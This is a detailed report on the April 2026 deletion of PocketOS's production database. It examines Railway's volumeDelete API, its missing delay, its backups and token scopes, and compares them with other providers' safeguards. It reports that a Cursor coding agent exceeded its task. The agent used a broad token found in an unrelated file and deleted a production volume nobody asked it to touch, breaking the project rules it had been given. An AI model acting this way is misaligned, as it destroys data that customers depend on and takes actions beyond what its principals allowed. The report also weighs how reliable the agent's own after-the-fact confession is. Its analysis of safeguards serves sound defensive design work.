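# Railway's API design and backups in the PocketOS database deletion

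## The deletion of 24 April 2026 and the systems involved

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company whose customers are mostly car rental firms. It did so with a single command to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The backups in PocketOS's Railway account disappeared too, so PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. Railway recovered the missing records two days after the deletion. By then the founder had published a post about the deletion, which included the agent's written account of its own mistakes and eventually received several million views.

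### The companies and the software

Rental firms use PocketOS to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post on X that some of them have subscribed for five years and cannot operate without it. The post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, is the main source for what happened on PocketOS's side.

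Railway rents computing infrastructure to software developers, running their code and databases on its own machines or on rented ones. Jake Cooper, who had worked at Bloomberg and Uber, founded the company in 2020 and is its chief executive. In the spring of 2026 it had 35 staff and three million users, with about 100,000 more signing up each week, according to Latent Space's *Railway* (2026), a podcast interview with Cooper. Cooper also said that for the previous six months Railway had prioritized AI agents as a way to build and deploy software. On 17 April Railway's changelog listed a remote MCP server, a service that offers an AI agent a fixed set of tools over the Model Context Protocol. Crane complained that the company was promoting it on X the day before his database was deleted. The agent that deleted the database did not use that server.

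Cursor, made by a San Francisco company, is a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent sends the user's request to a language model, carries out the steps the model proposes, such as editing files or running commands, and returns the results to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is done. Crane had set Cursor to use Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic. He stressed this because he expected vendors to tell him he should have used a better model.

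Cursor, Anthropic and Railway are separate companies, though press reports have confused their relationships. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), a report for ABC News, describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) says Anthropic operates Cursor. PocketOS was a customer of both Cursor and Railway, and the agent connected to Railway from Crane's side, as any customer's software would.

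### Volumes, environments, tokens and backups

A database keeps its records in files on a disk. On Railway, that disk is a volume, which is storage that a customer attaches to a service (a running program, such as a web server or a database) and that keeps its contents when the service restarts. A database has no records to serve without its volume.

Developers keep separate copies of their software so that they can test changes without affecting paying customers. Railway calls these copies environments. Typically, one named production serves customers and one named staging is for tests. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, writes in the company's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that environments exist so that an action in one "doesn't reach into another".

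People usually manage all this through Railway's dashboard, a set of web pages with buttons and warnings. Programs use the API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one piece of software can send to another over the internet. Railway's public API uses GraphQL, a language that separates queries, which read information, from mutations, which change something. One mutation is volumeDelete. In the form the agent used, it takes only the identifier of the volume to delete, a long string of letters and digits that doesn't indicate what the volume holds.

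Each request to the API also carries a token, a secret string that serves as the caller's credentials. Anyone who holds the token can do everything it permits, so an agent that finds one in a text file on a developer's laptop can use it just as the developer can.

A backup is a second copy of data, and it is useful only if it survives whatever destroyed the original. Railway's customers can take or schedule volume backups, which are snapshots of a volume. Railway says it also keeps "disaster backups" off site in case of hardware or data centre failure, whether or not customers have set up their own.

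### Timeline

- Friday 24 April. The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key did not match what the system expected. It set about fixing this by deleting a Railway volume. For that it needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool, and did not know that it also permitted volumeDelete. The agent sent the command, with the identifier of a production volume. Railway's API asked for no confirmation, and by Crane's account the whole thing took nine seconds. Within ten minutes Crane was writing publicly to Cooper on X. Cooper answered: "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." (Evals are automated tests of how an AI system behaves.)

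- Saturday 25 April. PocketOS restored its service from the three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings. He published his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

- Sunday 26 April. Crane and Cooper made contact, and Railway restored the data, within 30 minutes by both men's account. Leib places Crane's announcement on Sunday. The same announcement carries the date 27 April in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). A message that Crane posted late on Sunday in the United States would show Monday's date to a reader further east, which probably explains the difference.

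- Monday 27 April. Cooper wrote on X that Railway had been working on a product called Guardrails, and promised more the next day.

- Tuesday 28 April. Railway published Abdelwahab's post, which confirmed the deletion and the recovery and announced that deletions through the API would from then on wait 48 hours. The date 29 April also circulates for this post, but the 28th has better support: Leib, writing that same week, names Tuesday, and Tuesday is the day for which Cooper had promised news.

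- Friday 1 May. Railway listed "undoable volume deletes" in its changelog.

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April. Crane, writing on a Saturday, said it took place "yesterday afternoon" and, further down, on a Friday. Some sources give the wrong date. Leib describes Sunday as the day after the incident, which would put it on 25 April, and other pages give 1 May.

### The harm to rental firms

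The restored database was missing every reservation made in the previous three months and every customer who had signed up in that time. Crane wrote that people arrived at car rental firms on Saturday morning to collect vehicles, and the firms had no record of who they were.

The firms and Crane pieced the bookings together by hand. They used the history of charges at Stripe, which processed the payments, and found some appointments in calendars linked to PocketOS and others in customers' email confirmations.

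PocketOS subscribers who had joined after the date of the old backup no longer had an account in the restored database, but Stripe still held their details and kept billing them. Crane expected that matching the two sets of records would take weeks. He wrote this before he knew that the data would be recovered, so it describes the damage as it stood on Saturday evening. He did not say how many firms or bookings were affected, or give a sum of money.

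OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI incidents, describes a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is roughly the time between the deletion and when he wrote the post. By then his customers were already working again on the old data, "with significant data gaps", and he did not say how long the service was fully down. The gaps lasted longer than 30 hours, until Railway recovered the data on Sunday.

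### Whose word the facts rest on

Crane and Railway had opposed interests that week, so the points on which they agree are fairly secure. Crane had contacted lawyers and was telling readers to reconsider their choice of provider, while Railway had a reputation to protect among customers who kept databases with it. Abdelwahab reprinted the command that Crane had published. He confirmed that the request carried a valid token with access to the entire account, that the volume was in production use, and that the API ran the deletion immediately. Both sides also say that the data was recovered.

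There is less evidence for what led up to the command. Railway's systems would have recorded a request arriving with a token, but the agent produced that request in a session on the customer's side. Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database, but he is probably relying on Crane. Crane is the only first-hand source for the credential mismatch, the unrelated file, the token's original purpose and the rules he had given the agent. The reported harm to the rental firms also depends on his account, though a three-month gap in a reservation system would cause much of what he describes.

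Cursor and Anthropic might have been able to say more about the session. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery. ABC News had asked both for comment but did not print a reply.

Most of the other coverage repeats Crane's post, and some of it predates the recovery. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, reproduces Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), which treats the lost data as irretrievable. The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, doesn't mention the recovery. Months after the deletion, Smith (2026) wrote in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent had found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud, when it had found a Railway token.

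### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it and published the answer as a written confession. The agent opened with a rule in capitals, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and said that it had guessed. It wrote that it had assumed a deletion through the API would affect only staging, without checking whether the volume's identifier was shared between environments or reading Railway's documentation. It also said that nobody had requested the destructive step, and it ended by listing the principles it had violated.

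Crane took this as proof that two layers of safety instructions had failed: Cursor's system prompt (the standing text that the editor places before every request) and PocketOS's own project rules. This slightly overstates the case, because the one rule on destructive actions that the agent quoted in full concerns git commands, such as a forced push that overwrites a codebase's history, and does not mention cloud storage. The agent applied the rule to volumes only after the damage, when it was explaining itself. A sensible reader would apply it the same way, but the deletion violated the rule's intent rather than its wording.

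The agent's answer may not reveal much about the cause. Programmers debated this on Hacker News, in the thread that Crane opened as jeremyccrane, *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. Sceptics argued that a language model asked "why did you do that?" produces new text from whatever the session has recorded so far. In their view, it has no access to the computation behind the earlier command, so it composes a reason that fits the record, much as an outsider reading the same log might. Others replied that current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and that this text can remain in the session for the model to consult. The sceptics answered that such reasoning does not reliably match what drives the output. One commenter took a middle position, which seems about right, that such an answer can point to what in the prompt or the files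 probably set off the behaviour, as long as nobody accepts it uncritically.

Two points in the agent's confession could be checked against the session log: whether it opened Railway's documentation, and whether Crane had ever asked for a deletion. Crane's post includes the confession but not the log, so outsiders have to trust him on these points, and there is no particular reason not to. No log entry could confirm the agent's statement that it "guessed" the deletion would stay within staging, because that statement is about why it acted. The explanation is plausible, given that the agent was working in staging at the time, but a model would also be likely to write it once the conversation had made plain that a staging task had destroyed production data.

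The command named a production volume by its exact identifier. Neither Crane's nor Abdelwahab's published account explains how an agent working in staging got that identifier.

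## How one API call deleted a volume with no confirmation

The agent deleted the volume with curl, a standard command-line program for sending web requests. The request included the address of Railway's API, the token, and a one-line body giving the operation and the volume. Abdelwahab describes how the API had always treated such requests: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs."

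### What the server checked

Programs send every GraphQL operation to the same address, or endpoint, by the same method, POST, so a request that lists a customer's projects differs from one that deletes a volume only in its body. Anyone skimming a log of the agent's commands would have had to read to the end of the line to find the deletion.

The token was a bearer token, so the server did not check who was presenting it, only that it was valid and, presumably, that it covered the volume. It did cover the volume, because it was an account token. The server did not ask for two-factor authentication (2FA), such as a one-time code from a phone. A comment in the source code of Railway's command-line tool, in a version older than the incident, reads "API tokens bypass 2FA on the backend".

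The request body was `mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }` (identifier shortened here). Crane said that before acting on it, the server could have checked whether a running service was using the volume, limited how quickly one caller could issue destructive commands, or considered which environment the caller meant.

The missing environment identifier may matter more than the rest. Railway's guide *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume as it exists in one environment. The source code of Railway's command-line tool from spring 2026 follows the same distinction. The tool sends both the volume's and the environment's identifiers to attach a volume, detach it or change where it is mounted, but only the volume's identifier to rename or delete it.

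This suggests how an agent working in staging could have had the identifier of a production volume. If PocketOS's staging environment was a copy of production, the volume may have had the same identifier in both, and a request meant for staging would have deleted the production data too. The agent's admission that it never checked whether the identifier "was shared across environments" is consistent with this explanation. It is also consistent with the agent having used the token to list every volume in the account and picked the wrong one.

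### The slower path through the dashboard

Deleting the same volume through the dashboard would have taken several more steps. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* explains them with simplified code. He wrote the post between late August 2025 and mid-February 2026, so it describes the system as it was some months before PocketOS lost its database.

1. The user chooses to delete the volume. Railway stages the change, which means adding it to a list of pending changes that the user can review or discard. Nothing happens until the user deploys the list.
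2. The server checks that the user has access to the environment. For a destructive change the user must also be an admin and, with 2FA configured, must complete it.
3. The server starts a workflow in Temporal, a program that records each step of a long-running process, so that the process can wait for days and survive a restart.
4. The workflow writes a deletion time, 48 hours ahead, into the volume's database record and emails the admins.
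5. The workflow waits. If someone cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
6. If 48 hours pass without a cancellation, a second workflow detaches the volume from its service and destroys the data on disk.

If a step in the delayed workflow fails, the workflow clears the deletion time and reports the error.

Not all of these safeguards would have stopped the agent. The token was Crane's own, so it would probably have passed an admin check. A 2FA prompt might have blocked the deletion, but Crane does not say whether his account used 2FA. The agent could also have staged the change and then deployed it. The delay would have worked whatever the agent did next, because Crane was writing to Cooper on X within ten minutes and would have had more than 47 hours left to cancel.

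The published code also contains a way around the delay. The function that starts the delayed workflow opens with a test:

`if (!delayDeletion || !user || !patchId)`

The function deletes the volume immediately if the caller has not asked for a delay, or if the request has no user or no patch ID. A patch ID identifies a batch of staged changes. Abdelwahab writes that the function supports "direct cleanup" as well as delayed deletion.

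A call to volumeDelete does not come from a batch of staged changes, so it would have had no patch ID, and that alone would have sent it down the immediate branch. This is an inference, because Abdelwahab simplified the code for publication and left out the part of the server that handles volumeDelete. That part may have deleted the volume without reaching the patch ID check. Either way, the volume was deleted immediately. If the inference is right, Railway had chosen a risky default, because the function carried out an irreversible deletion when it lacked the information to schedule a reversible one. It could have returned an error instead.

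### How the API missed out on the delay

Railway introduced delayed deletion for whole projects first. *Project Deletion Grace Period, Railpack Improvements*, which Railway published on 21 March 2025, explains that customers kept deleting projects by mistake and asking the company to restore them, which was only sometimes possible. After the change, a deleted project stayed recoverable for 48 hours, during which the owner could undo the deletion or force it through at once.

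Railway extended restoration to deleted volumes on 22 August 2025. Until then, deleting a volume had been final, according to Railway's *Image Upgrades, Passkeys, Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025). In that announcement, Railway told customers that "when you delete a volume, it won't vanish instantly". It mentioned no exception for the API, but one existed for the next eight months. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway acknowledged in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that the dashboard had the safety net, while the API's volumeDelete call "removed volumes immediately, with no recovery path".

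Railway has not explained why it left the API out. Abdelwahab hints at a reason in his incident post, where he calls immediate execution the contract that customers' automated pipelines and deploy scripts have relied on. Some scripts might break if a volume remained for two days, for instance if they counted volumes against a limit, but most would probably be unaffected.

At least one other customer lost production data through the same call that month. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) described a PostgreSQL database that would not start because two volumes were mounted at the same location. The customer tried to fix the conflict by deleting one of them with volumeDelete on 13 April, at about 20:40 UTC, but mistakenly deleted the one that held the production data. The customer asked whether Railway had any snapshot or backup from before the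 deletion.

A Railway employee, posting as sam-a, replied that the deletion was permanent. The employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that "the GraphQL API bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The employee cited the warning in the API documentation and did not offer a restore. The forum's software later marked the thread as solved for inactivity.

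The post does not mention an AI agent, and people make this mistake too. The customer was trying to repair a fault, had to choose between two opaque identifiers, and had no chance to correct a wrong choice. This was eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. The employee's answer shows that Railway's support staff knew about the exception and treated it as documented behaviour.

A loss from around February 2026 may be a similar case. In *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, davidmreed describes using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes infrastructure to match a configuration file. After an import went wrong, Terraform deleted and recreated a service, and the service's volume was deleted too. Railway answered that it could not recover data after user-initiated deletions, including those made through Terraform. The thread doesn't establish which API call Terraform made, but here too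 automation deleted a volume and the customer could not undo it.

### Was it a "legacy endpoint"?

In April 2026, Railway's guide presented volumeDelete as the way to delete a volume through the API. A warning right beside the command read, "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data". The guide did not describe the command as outdated or recommend another. In his post on the incident, Abdelwahab writes that the agent skipped Railway's protections "by going directly to that legacy endpoint". Programmers usually call software legacy when a company still runs it but wants people to stop using it, and the guide does not support that reading.

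Railway's own command-line tool sent the same mutation, also with only the volume's identifier, when a customer typed `railway volume delete`. Railway's *Public API*, the introduction to the documentation, calls the public API "the same API that powers the Railway dashboard".

The label "legacy" has some support, because the agent sent its request to an address on Railway's .app domain, while the documentation gives the .com domain. The rest of the address is identical, so the .app version is probably an older name for the same service. The label is fair if it means that the code behind volumeDelete was older than the delay and that nobody had updated it, but it could wrongly suggest that PocketOS's agent had found an abandoned interface.

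Abdelwahab also lists the command-line tool, with the dashboard, among the parts of Railway that make destructive actions hard to do by accident and easy to undo. Its source code supports only the claim about accidents. The tool looks up the volume's name and asks whether the user is sure, with "no" as the default answer. It then asks for a 2FA code if the user has logged in personally and has 2FA switched on. But these checks run on the user's computer, before the tool sends the server the delete request. The `--yes` option skips the confirmation question. If an agent runs the tool without an interactive terminal and without that option, the tool stops with an error message recommending `--yes`.

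After those checks, the tool sent the same command the agent had sent. So before Railway changed the API, a deletion from the command line was apparently just as final. This is consistent with the employee's statement that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

### Cooper's two statements

Cooper first told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", which is odd given the guide and the forum reply. Cooper later defended the API by saying, accurately, that Railway honours delete requests from authenticated callers, which means the deletion was possible.

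The rest of Cooper's first reply suggests a way to reconcile them. He added that Railway had evals for this, but tests of an AI system have no bearing on a GraphQL command sent from a customer's laptop. Railway does run evals on its own agent, a chat assistant in the dashboard that stages every destructive operation for the user to review. Cooper probably assumed at first that this assistant, or another of Railway's tools for agents, had deleted the database. But his first reply was wrong about the API, which had done what its documentation described, and it gave Crane reason to think that something had malfunctioned.

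### Where a confirmation could go

Crane complained that the API had no step like "type DELETE to confirm", and he demanded that every destructive operation require a confirmation "that cannot be auto-completed by an agent". Many programmers found the complaint confused, because APIs are meant to be called by programs, with nobody at a keyboard to type a confirmation. They argued that the software a person uses should ask for confirmation before it calls the API. They added that an agent already trying to delete a volume would answer "yes".

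Crane demanded a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself. Crane's examples include typing the volume's name, which doesn't meet that demand because an agent can look up the name and supply it. They also include approval by text message or email, which does meet it unless the agent has access to the owner's phone or inbox.

Leaving confirmation to the client works when the client is a dashboard with a person in front of it. Here the client was an agent writing its own request, so any check in Railway's dashboard or command-line tool was irrelevant. Cursor could have held the command for approval, and Crane criticises it for not doing so. But Railway's server was the one point that every deletion had to pass through, and a server can guard against mistaken deletions in several ways without asking anyone to confirm.

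The simplest safeguard would be to make volumeDelete require an environment as well as a volume. The agent would then have had to write "staging", where it believed it was working, and the server could have deleted only the staging copy or refused because the volume wasn't there. This check suits a program because it compares the environment the caller names with the volume's actual environment. It would have caught the mistake the agent later described, but not a deliberate decision to delete production.

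A deletion-protection flag is a setting that makes the server refuse to delete a volume or database until the caller switches the flag off in a separate request. An agent with a token that has enough permissions can do that, and some developers want it to, because they expect an agent told to delete a server to clear any obstacles. The PocketOS agent was already working around one obstacle when it deleted the volume. Still, a refusal would have shown the agent that someone had marked this volume as worth keeping. The flag gives much stronger protection if the token that can delete volumes or databases cannot also change the flag.

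In a two-step deletion, the server answers the first request with a list of what would be deleted and a one-time code, and deletes nothing until it receives a second request containing that code. The code is valid only for that list, so if anything on the list changes in the meantime, the caller has to start again. An agent can send the second request immediately after the first, in which case the scheme delays the deletion by only a few seconds. The main benefit is that the caller receives the list before anything is deleted. If the server had replied that the volume belonged to a production database, the model would have had that information when it chose its next step, though we can't know whether it would have stopped.

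Out-of-band approval means the server contacts the owner through a separate channel, such as email, and waits for an answer. This returns the decision to a person but breaks every script that deletes things unattended. Many teams create a temporary environment for each proposed code change and delete it afterwards, so they would have to approve dozens of these deletions manually. A provider could require approval only for production volumes, provided customers label their environments properly.

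With delayed deletion, the server accepts the request and reports success but keeps the data for two more days. Callers don't have to change their scripts, and the provider pays for the extra storage. The delay limits the damage, but the database may still go offline. The data is still lost if nobody notices in time, or if the caller can force immediate deletion, as owners could from March 2025 when deleting projects. Someone would probably notice within two days that a busy production database was gone, but a forgotten archive could easily be lost.

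By December 2026 Railway had also tried to block AI agents from deleting single files from a volume. According to the documentation for Railway's command-line tool, the command for this "refuses to run when invoked by an AI agent". The same page lists no such restriction for the command that deletes the whole volume.

Of these measures, delayed deletion fits the PocketOS case best. It does not depend on the agent reading a warning or on Crane having set a flag beforehand, and Railway had already built it.

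### Other providers' delete calls

Railway was not unusual in letting a single request destroy a volume. The cloud provider DigitalOcean also lets a program permanently delete a volume by sending one request with a token and the volume's identifier, according to its *How to Detach and Delete Volumes*, which it last verified on 24 November 2026. In the web control panel, a person must first enter the volume's name. DigitalOcean's command-line tool asks for confirmation unless the user adds `--force`, according to *doctl compute volume delete*. As at Railway, the protection against mistakes is in the software people use rather than in the API.

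DigitalOcean's deletion request uses the DELETE method, so its purpose is visible at the start of the command, while Railway's uses POST. DigitalOcean also tells customers that deletion is final whether they use the control panel or the API. Railway's dashboard gives customers 48 hours to restore a deleted volume, and a customer who had once done so could reasonably expect the same from the API.

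Amazon's Relational Database Service (RDS) is the clearest contrast. AWS runs the whole database for the customer, so it knows when a request would delete a database, whereas a provider of plain volumes knows only that the request would delete a disk. Almost eight years before PocketOS lost its database, AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) announced a flag that makes the server refuse even a properly authenticated deletion. AWS enforces the flag in its web console, command-line tool and API.

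The flag is on by default for databases that customers create in the console, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. To delete one there, a customer must turn off the flag, decide whether to keep a final snapshot and the automated backups, and type "delete me" into a box. AWS asks customers to contact support immediately after an accidental deletion, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days".

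A program that deletes a database through the RDS API does not have to type a confirmation. But according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, the technical description of the call, it must either name a final snapshot, which AWS takes before deleting the database, or explicitly decline one. A request containing only an identifier, like the one the PocketOS agent sent, does not meet that requirement. An agent could still add the parameter that skips the snapshot, and by default AWS deletes the automated backups along with the database. AWS keeps any snapshots the customer took manually.

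Akamai, which runs the Linode cloud, makes it no easier than DigitalOcean does to recover a deleted volume. Akamai's *Delete a volume* describes a single call that "cannot be undone" and that can delete any volume except one being migrated. But Akamai accepts the call only from a token with permission to change volumes, which is separate from the permissions for other parts of the account. If a customer had limited a token to managing web domains, it could not have deleted a database there.

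## What the token allowed

Railway's customers could not manually create a domain-only token like Akamai's, and after the deletion the two sides disagreed about how much choice PocketOS had had. Crane wrote that "every token is effectively root", referring to the Unix user with unrestricted access. According to Abdelwahab, "the right scope existed", but Railway's process for creating tokens had made it hard to spot.

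A provider can limit which resources a token can access, such as a single project, or which operations it can perform, such as changing domains but not deleting volumes. Railway's manually created tokens were limited by resource but had almost no limits by operation, which explains most of the disagreement.

### Railway's four credentials

Railway's API accepts account, workspace, project and OAuth tokens. Railway's documentation already described all four in January 2026, three months before the deletion.

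The agent had found an account token, which can do anything its owner may do in every workspace the owner belongs to. A workspace is a shared space where a team or company keeps its projects. Customers create an account token by choosing "No workspace" from a dropdown in their account settings. The label is confusing because it sounds like it gives less access than a named workspace, when it actually gives more. The documentation described this as "the broadest scope" and warned customers not to share such a token, but a customer filling in the form might not have read that page.

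Choosing a named workspace in the same dropdown produces a workspace token. It reaches every project in that workspace and nothing outside it.

Project tokens come from a different page, in the project's settings, and each works in only one environment of that project. Crane called his token a "CLI token", but Railway has no separate token type for its command-line tool. According to Railway's documentation, the tool accepts a project token through the `RAILWAY_TOKEN` setting and an account or workspace token through `RAILWAY_API_TOKEN`.

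OAuth is a standard way to give an outside application access to an account without handing over a password or key. Railway launched its version, "Login with Railway", on 30 January 2026. The application asks for a level of access, and the user approves it on a consent screen and picks the workspaces or projects to share. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer, member and admin levels for workspaces, and viewer and member levels for projects. An application never gets more access than the user has.

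### How roles limit a token

A person's permissions also depend on their role in the workspace. Railway's *Workspaces* lists three roles: Admin, Member and Deployer. Members can create volumes and change service settings, but only Admins can delete volumes, services or projects. Deployers can do little beyond viewing projects and deploying code through GitHub. These limits predate the deletion, since Railway described them to customers around December 2025.

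An account token can do only what its owner is "authorized to do", so a Member's account token should fail to call volumeDelete. A Railway employee's answer from around March 2026 supports this. When a customer asked why the API had refused to delete a service (brezzy1337, in *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*), the employee replied that a personal token would work "given your ADMIN role". Nobody seems to have published a test of volumeDelete with a Member's token.

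A workspace token authenticates as the workspace and not as a person, so it has no personal role to inherit. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat one "as equivalent to workspace admin access". A workspace token can therefore probably do more inside a single workspace than a Member's account token, even though the documentation ranks account tokens as the broadest.

### What Crane and Railway each got right

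Crane wrote that Railway's tokens "are not scoped by operation, by environment, or by resource" and that the API had no role-based access control. He was wrong about environments and resources, because project tokens are limited to one environment and workspace tokens to one workspace. He was also wrong about roles, at least according to the documentation.

Crane was right about operations, which mattered most here. An Admin who created an account or workspace token could not exclude deletion from its permissions. Crane was almost certainly an Admin, since he was the founder and his token did delete a volume. "Effectively root" is a fair description of his token, though not of every token Railway issued.

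Abdelwahab was right that the process was confusing, and Railway had known it for months. When it announced OAuth, the company described how customers of other platforms had to create a Railway token with the right scope, paste it in, and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

The dashboard's layout was part of the problem, but narrow tokens also often failed at ordinary jobs, so customers moved to broader ones. In June 2025 a customer, da1z, found that a project token could not create a service in one environment (*use railway api to create service in project?*). Another forum user explained that a service belongs to every environment of a project, while a project token covers only one. A team token worked, but da1z objected to using one with access to "all my projects" for such a small job. In August 2026 outbreakca asked which token could change a service's settings with the least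 privilege (*Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*). The only answer came from another customer, who had found that project tokens fail and that a workspace token is the narrowest that works.

Advice on Railway's forum also encouraged people to use tokens with broad access. Early in 2026, kamihouse was trying to list projects with a project token (*RAILWAY_TOKEN not working on cli*). The solution pinned to the thread was to create a personal token, with the instruction "DONT SELECT A WORKSPACE". Around May 2026, after the PocketOS deletion, a customer asked how to connect an AI agent securely (veveeavatar, *My manus ai cannot use my railway token to config*). Railway's support bot recommended an account token and told the customer to select "No workspace" for full account access.

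### A token for managing domains

Abdelwahab's claim that the right scope existed is true only if one of Railway's credentials could have managed PocketOS's web domains but not deleted the production volume. The table shows whether each one probably could, assuming PocketOS kept its database in the same project as the services that used the domains. Crane doesn't say whether it did.

| Credential | Could it manage production domains? | Could it delete the production volume? |
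|---|---|---|
| Account token of an Admin | Yes | Yes |
| Workspace token | Yes | Yes |
| Project token for production | Unclear | Probably, by September 2026 |
| Account token of a Member | Probably | Probably not |
| OAuth token at the project's member level | Probably | Probably not |

A project token, which looks like the natural choice, may not have been able to manage domains at all. The source code of Railway's command-line tool shows that adding a custom domain takes two requests. The first checks whether the domain is available and includes only the domain's name. The second creates the domain and includes the project, environment and service. The server can check the second request against the project token's environment, but the first doesn't specify an environment, so the server might refuse it.

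Customers' reports don't settle the question. Around March 2026, a customer running Railway's tool inside Cursor could deploy code but not attach a custom domain (seanbnu, in *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain while other commands work fine*). Another forum user blamed a project token and wrote that such tokens cannot attach custom domains. That diagnosis is doubtful because `railway whoami`, which does not work with project tokens, had worked in the same session. In August 2026, a customer who wanted to automate custom domain creation wrote on Railway's forum that support had directed him back to account tokens. If that was Railway's standard advice, Crane had used the type of token that Railway recommended for the job.

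The best evidence on whether a project token can delete a volume is a customer complaint from about 8 September 2026, *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*. In it, 0xsikipon reported that project tokens can "create, update, and delete volumes" but cannot rename them. The customer believed this was because a rename request specifies only the volume, so the server has no environment to check against the token.

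A delete request from Railway's command-line tool also names only the volume, so by the same reasoning the server should refuse it too. Perhaps the server looks up the environment itself when deleting, or perhaps 0xsikipon never tried a deletion. Railway had not replied to the complaint and had changed how volumeDelete worked since April, so the complaint is weak evidence of what a project token could do on the day PocketOS lost its database. Still, 0xsikipon was using these tokens to manage volumes, and nothing in Railway's documentation contradicts the complaint.

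If the report is right, a production project token would not have saved the database. Customer-facing domains belong to the production environment, so a token for managing them has to work there, and the database was in the same environment. Limiting a token to one environment protects the other environments. Keeping the database in a separate project would have helped.

A project token for staging would have been safer for the agent to find, since it should not work on production. But that restriction might not have held if the volume had the same identifier in both environments. Railway has not published the rule that determines whether a staging token can delete a volume that production also uses.

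The Member's account token is the most practical of the safer options. Crane could have invited a second user as a Member and created the token from that account. Railway does not charge for extra seats. Domains aren't on the published list of a Member's permissions, but changing a service's settings is, and that probably covers them. An agent with this token could still have taken PocketOS offline by deleting variables (the stored settings and passwords that a service needs to run), but the customer records would have survived.

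In principle, a member-level OAuth token for a single project is the most restricted option, because it limits which resources the token can reach and, roughly, which operations it can perform. brezzy1337's case suggests that Railway's server enforced the limit on operations. The token could create services but not delete them, and the employee diagnosed it as an OAuth token without admin access. Railway also stops these tokens from creating project tokens. Around July 2026, its support bot told meetz016 in *OAuth deploy flow failing on project token creation* that this is because a project token would keep working after the user had withdrawn the application's access.

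Railway built its OAuth support for applications that act on behalf of other people. To use it for one script, Crane would have had to register an application, approve it himself, exchange a code for a token and arrange to renew it. Few developers would do that to manage a handful of domains.

Abdelwahab's claim is defensible but generous. Railway had credentials that would probably have done the job safely, but using them required creating a second user or building an OAuth application. A clearer form would have steered Crane towards the workspace token, but that token could have deleted the same volume, and the project token probably could have too.

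A token limited to domains would have been much simpler, and the API didn't rule it out. Railway's *Manage Domains with the Public API* gives separate commands for adding, updating and deleting a custom domain. The server already distinguishes these from volumeDelete, so Railway could have let customers choose which commands a token could use.

### Earlier requests for narrower tokens

Crane wrote that Railway's customers had been asking for scoped tokens for years and that Railway had not shipped them. Customers had been asking for years, but they asked for several different things, and Railway delivered some of them.

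Around 2023, an anonymous customer asked in *Create API Tokens for Team* for tokens that belonged to a team rather than to one person, partly so that colleagues could see that a token existed. Railway later added workspace tokens, but for a long time only a token's creator could see it.

Requests for read-only tokens were less successful. Around August 2025, mariocodesforfun asked in the thread *API Token Read Only Access* whether Railway had them. The reply was that tokens should inherit the user's role, so a customer could invite someone as a Deployer and use that person's token. This is a partial answer at best, because Deployers cannot view logs, one of the main things a read-only tool would need. Around January 2026, another customer wrote there that a read-only token would give "a little more peace of mind" when using Railway's command-line tool with AI agents.

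Around December 2025, Railway asked customers in its *Feedback* which other roles and permissions they wanted. All five who replied wanted different permissions in different environments, typically so developers could change things freely in a test environment but not in production. Railway marked the idea as under review. A few months later, brezzy1337 asked for tokens limited to reading, to creating, or to a list of approved mutations. With the last kind, Crane could have limited his token to managing domains. The employee who replied solved brezzy1337's immediate problem but did not respond to the request.

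In August 2026, after the deletion, a customer called dimau wrote in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* that they were worried an agent might delete production data and wanted to give it a read-only token. In the pinned answer, another forum user replied that Railway had none, and suggested using Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, and giving the agent written instructions to ask before doing anything destructive. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume despite having been given written instructions.

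### The position in December 2026

Abdelwahab promised in April that Railway would take "another look" at how it presented the choice of token, and wrote that tokens "should have scopes that match the task". In early December, Railway's documentation still described the same four credentials the same way. It listed no read-only token and no way to choose which operations a token could perform, and selecting "No workspace" still produced the token with the broadest access.

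Railway now offers access groups, which let an Admin decide which projects each person can reach, on plans with a minimum spending commitment. The groups limit what people can do when they sign in, including through the API, but workspace tokens still give access to every project. Admins can also reach every project whether or not they belong to a group, so access groups would not have restricted an Admin's account token like the one the agent found.

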